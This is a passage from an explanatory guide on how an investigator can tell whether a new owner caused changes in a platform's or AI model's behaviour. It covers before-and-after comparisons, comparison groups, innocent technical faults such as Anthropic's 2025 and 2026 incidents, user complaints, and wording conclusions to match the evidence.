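The study does not show that Musk's policies caused the rest of the increase. Hateful posts began to increase just before the purchase, and Hickey and colleagues suggest this may be because users were anticipating it. Outside events also contributed. The largest spike, in April 2023, coincided with a controversy over a beer advertisement featuring a transgender influencer. Without the peak week, the increase falls to 44%.

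Evidence on how many people saw the posts is weaker, because the researchers had no view counts from before the purchase and used likes instead. Total likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, mostly because there were more of these posts. Likes per post rose by only 13%. The paper gives the increase in likes on ordinary posts as 4% in one place and 24% in another, and its weekly averages imply 32%. All three are well below 70%, but the 70% rise looks much less unusual next to 32% than next to 4%.

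X also cut off the researchers' access to its data during the study. They had collected posts from five short periods a day, but for 2023 they had posts from only one period a day. A new owner can therefore weaken a before-and-after comparison without deleting any old records.

### Comparing the change with an unaffected group

The studies of keywords on TikTok and hate speech on X each compared one kind of post with another on the same platform. This helps show whether a change was specific to politics or hate speech, but every post on the platform had the same new owner. An investigator needs to compare the platform with services that did not change hands, like the neighbouring stations in the Sinclair study, to test whether a change is specific to the new owner.

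Suppose a model refused 12% of a fixed set of questions before a sale and 21% three months later. Over the same period, the average among comparable models that kept their owners rose from 12% to 15%. The difference between the two increases is

$$(21-12)-(15-12)=6\ \text{percentage points}$$

Three of the nine points probably reflect something that affected the whole industry, such as a new law or publicity about a particular danger. A decision by the new owner is only one possible explanation for the other six.

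This calculation assumes that the model's refusals would also have risen by three points without the sale. Statisticians call this the parallel trends assumption. It can't be tested directly, but an investigator with older measurements can check whether the models' refusals rose and fell together before the sale. If this model's refusals were already rising by two points every three months while the others' were steady, the old trend could account for two of the six points.

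The comparison models must also be unaffected by the sale. A rival assistant that rents its model from the same supplier could change for the same reason as the one under investigation, and subtracting its change would hide the effect. The result also depends on the method of calculation when the models start with different refusal rates. If the transferred model's rate rose from 12% to 21% and the comparison models' rate rose from 4% to 5%, subtracting one increase from the other would leave eight points to explain. But the comparison models' rate grew by a quarter, and the same growth would take the transferred model from 12% to 15%, leaving six points. Choosing comparison models with similar starting rates avoids having to decide which calculation is right.

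A large number of answers can make the result look more certain than it is. With 1,000 independent answers for each of the four percentages, the 95% interval for the six-point difference runs from about 1.6 to 10.4 points. But this interval reflects only the randomness of the answers, and models also drift by different amounts even when nobody sells them. Suppose refusals rose by 0, 1, 3, 4 and 7 points in five comparison models and by 9 points in the transferred model. If the sale had no effect and all six models were equally likely to have the largest increase, the transferred model would still have it one time in six. Collecting more answers would not lower that chance, but using 19 comparison models would lower it to one in 20.

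There will rarely be 19 models that are similar enough, but a comparison with fewer can still rule out the new owner as an explanation for much of a change. If the rate had also risen to 21% in the comparison models, little of the increase would be left to explain.

Comparing the model with a surviving copy of the old version shows what changed, but not whether the new controlling party caused the change, because the previous owner might have made the same update.

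### Innocent explanations

Technical faults can produce changes that look deliberate. In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company describes three that made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year:

- From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine change on 29 August greatly increased the number of misdirected requests.
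- On 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers began to make very unlikely tokens probable, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- An update to the way Claude chose tokens exposed a hidden bug in other software, which sometimes discarded the most likely token.

If Anthropic had been sold that week, the timing would have looked like strong evidence that the buyer caused the change. Comparing hosts would have helped to identify the actual cause. The second and third faults did not affect Claude on other companies' platforms, and the first affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, compared with 16% on Anthropic's own service in the worst hour. When answers change on one host but not on another that serves the same version, the cause is probably in how the first host runs the model.

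Some innocent changes in behaviour result from deliberate changes to the product. Early in 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for weeks that its work had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company traced the problem to three product changes, none of which affected the model's weights or the API.

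On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before answering, because some users were waiting too long. It reversed the decision on 7 April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. A change on 26 March was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful (Willison, 2026). On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls, according to LeadDev. The instruction made the code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

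Anthropic chose to reduce the model's reasoning to save time and to shorten its text to cut wordiness. It was not trying to make the code worse, so proof that a company made a change does not prove that the company wanted the result. An investigator could have narrowed down the cause by giving the model the same tasks through the API. If the model did as well as before, the fault was probably in the programming tool.

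After a sale, the investigator should also ask when work on a change began. If a heavily retrained model appears a few days after the sale closes, the seller had probably been preparing it for some time. The seller's release schedule and dated copies of the weights could confirm this.

### What user complaints can show

Complaints sometimes reveal a problem that formal tests miss. Anthropic says that when people began complaining about Claude Code in 2026, neither its tests nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems at first. The company's tests had also missed the 2025 faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

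Users are much less reliable at identifying the cause. TikTok's users noticed a real failure but blamed it on politics. The complaints about Claude in 2025 seemed to contradict one another because the faults affected different people. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of the people using Claude Code during the first fault had at least one request sent to the wrong server. Later messages in the same conversation usually went to the same server, so some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

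News of a sale can also prompt users to blame the buyer for faults that were already there. In Talking Points Memo's *TikTok Doesn't Want Us To Talk About the News* (2026), Hunter Walker describes how TikTok removed his video about Mussolini's great-grandson, a footballer, and rejected his appeal. TikTok restored the video after he wrote to its press office. Walker connects the removal with other creators' complaints since the change of ownership. But he began posting regularly only in May, so his experience cannot show whether TikTok would have removed the video under its old owners. YouTube accepted the video, but that doesn't settle the question either, because YouTube has its own rules.

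Dates can make complaints more informative. If complaints increase when the press reports a planned sale but before the buyer has any control, users' expectations are a likely explanation. It also helps to count complaints about competing services in the same weeks, since a general rise would suggest that the new owner isn't the cause. The most useful complaints include the full prompt and answer, because an investigator can send the prompt to the old and new versions many times and check whether their answers really differ.

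### Linking a change to a decision

To show that the new party made a change, an investigator needs evidence of what that party did. The table ranks five kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published instructions, such as old and new system prompts | What the operator told the model to do and, if someone tests them on the same weights, how they affect its answers | The published text may be incomplete, and it reveals nothing about retraining |
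| Change logs | What changed, when and, in an internal log, who approved it | The company writes them, and public versions often omit names and reasons |
| Internal messages | Why people made the change | A leak may be selective, and a message may describe a plan that nobody carried out |
| Testimony | What staff saw and discussed, including things nobody wrote down | Memory, loyalty and grudges can distort it |
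| Timing | That the change followed the handover | Coincidence is common |

Published instructions rank first as evidence because outsiders can test their effects, as reporters did with Grok. But the order depends on the question. Internal messages are better evidence of motive, because a system prompt that tells a shopping assistant to list the retailer's products first shows what the retailer did but may not explain why.

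Logs are most useful when the company writes each entry as events happen. In an entry dated 12 September in its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic reported that one of the faults also affected Claude Opus 3. It published its full explanation five days later. An investigator can compare such entries with their own measurements. If the model's answers changed a week before the first relevant entry, the log is incomplete or something else caused the change.

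A company's denial is also testimony. TikTok's statement that it had not changed its algorithm may be true, but Guinaudeau told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that outsiders had no way to verify it. xAI and Fireworks did not respond when researchers asked about suspected changes. Silence is even less informative than a denial, because it could have many causes, including concealment or a busy press office.

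An investigator who has the old version can apply the recorded change to it, such as a licensee's settings, and then remove the change to see whether the answers shift back. If adding the retailer's new instruction to the old version raises recommendations of its products from 42% to 60%, and the live service now recommends them 61% of the time, the instruction is enough to explain the shift. If the rate rises only to 45%, something else also contributed.

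### Wording the conclusion

A report should claim only as much as its evidence supports. These statements run from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "The outputs differ." | A difference clearly larger than the old version's normal variation |
| "The outputs changed between 3 and 10 May." | Repeated measurements before and after those dates |
| "The outputs changed more than those of comparable models." | An unaffected group that moved in step with the model before the handover |
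| "A decision by the new party is the most likely explanation." | Checks on the main innocent causes, and evidence that this party controlled whatever changed |
| "The new party made this change." | A reliable record or admission that it acted, and evidence that its action produced the difference |
| "The new party made this change to favour its own products." | All of the above evidence about its action, plus messages, instructions or testimony that reveal its purpose |

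An investigator does not always need every row. Anthropic's admission is enough to establish, without a comparison group, that the company added the instruction that made Claude Code's work worse. The figures for X support the claim that hateful posts were about 50% more frequent after the purchase, but a fair report would add in the same paragraph that the rise began before the purchase. Otherwise, many readers will assume that the purchase caused it.

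Findings of no change also need to state their limits. For the April audit of TikTok, "We found no difference in reach, but could not rule out a moderate one" would be accurate, while "We found no bias" would overstate the result.

Before publishing, the investigator should send the company the exact claim, with dates and examples, and ask whether a fault, a supplier's update or a planned release could explain the change. The final wording should name the party and what it changed. If TikTok's recommendations shifted next month, "the new owners changed the algorithm" could be wrong even if the shift was real, because the update might have come from ByteDance. Until someone obtained the records, a report could say only that the recommendations had changed and that it was not clear which company was responsible.
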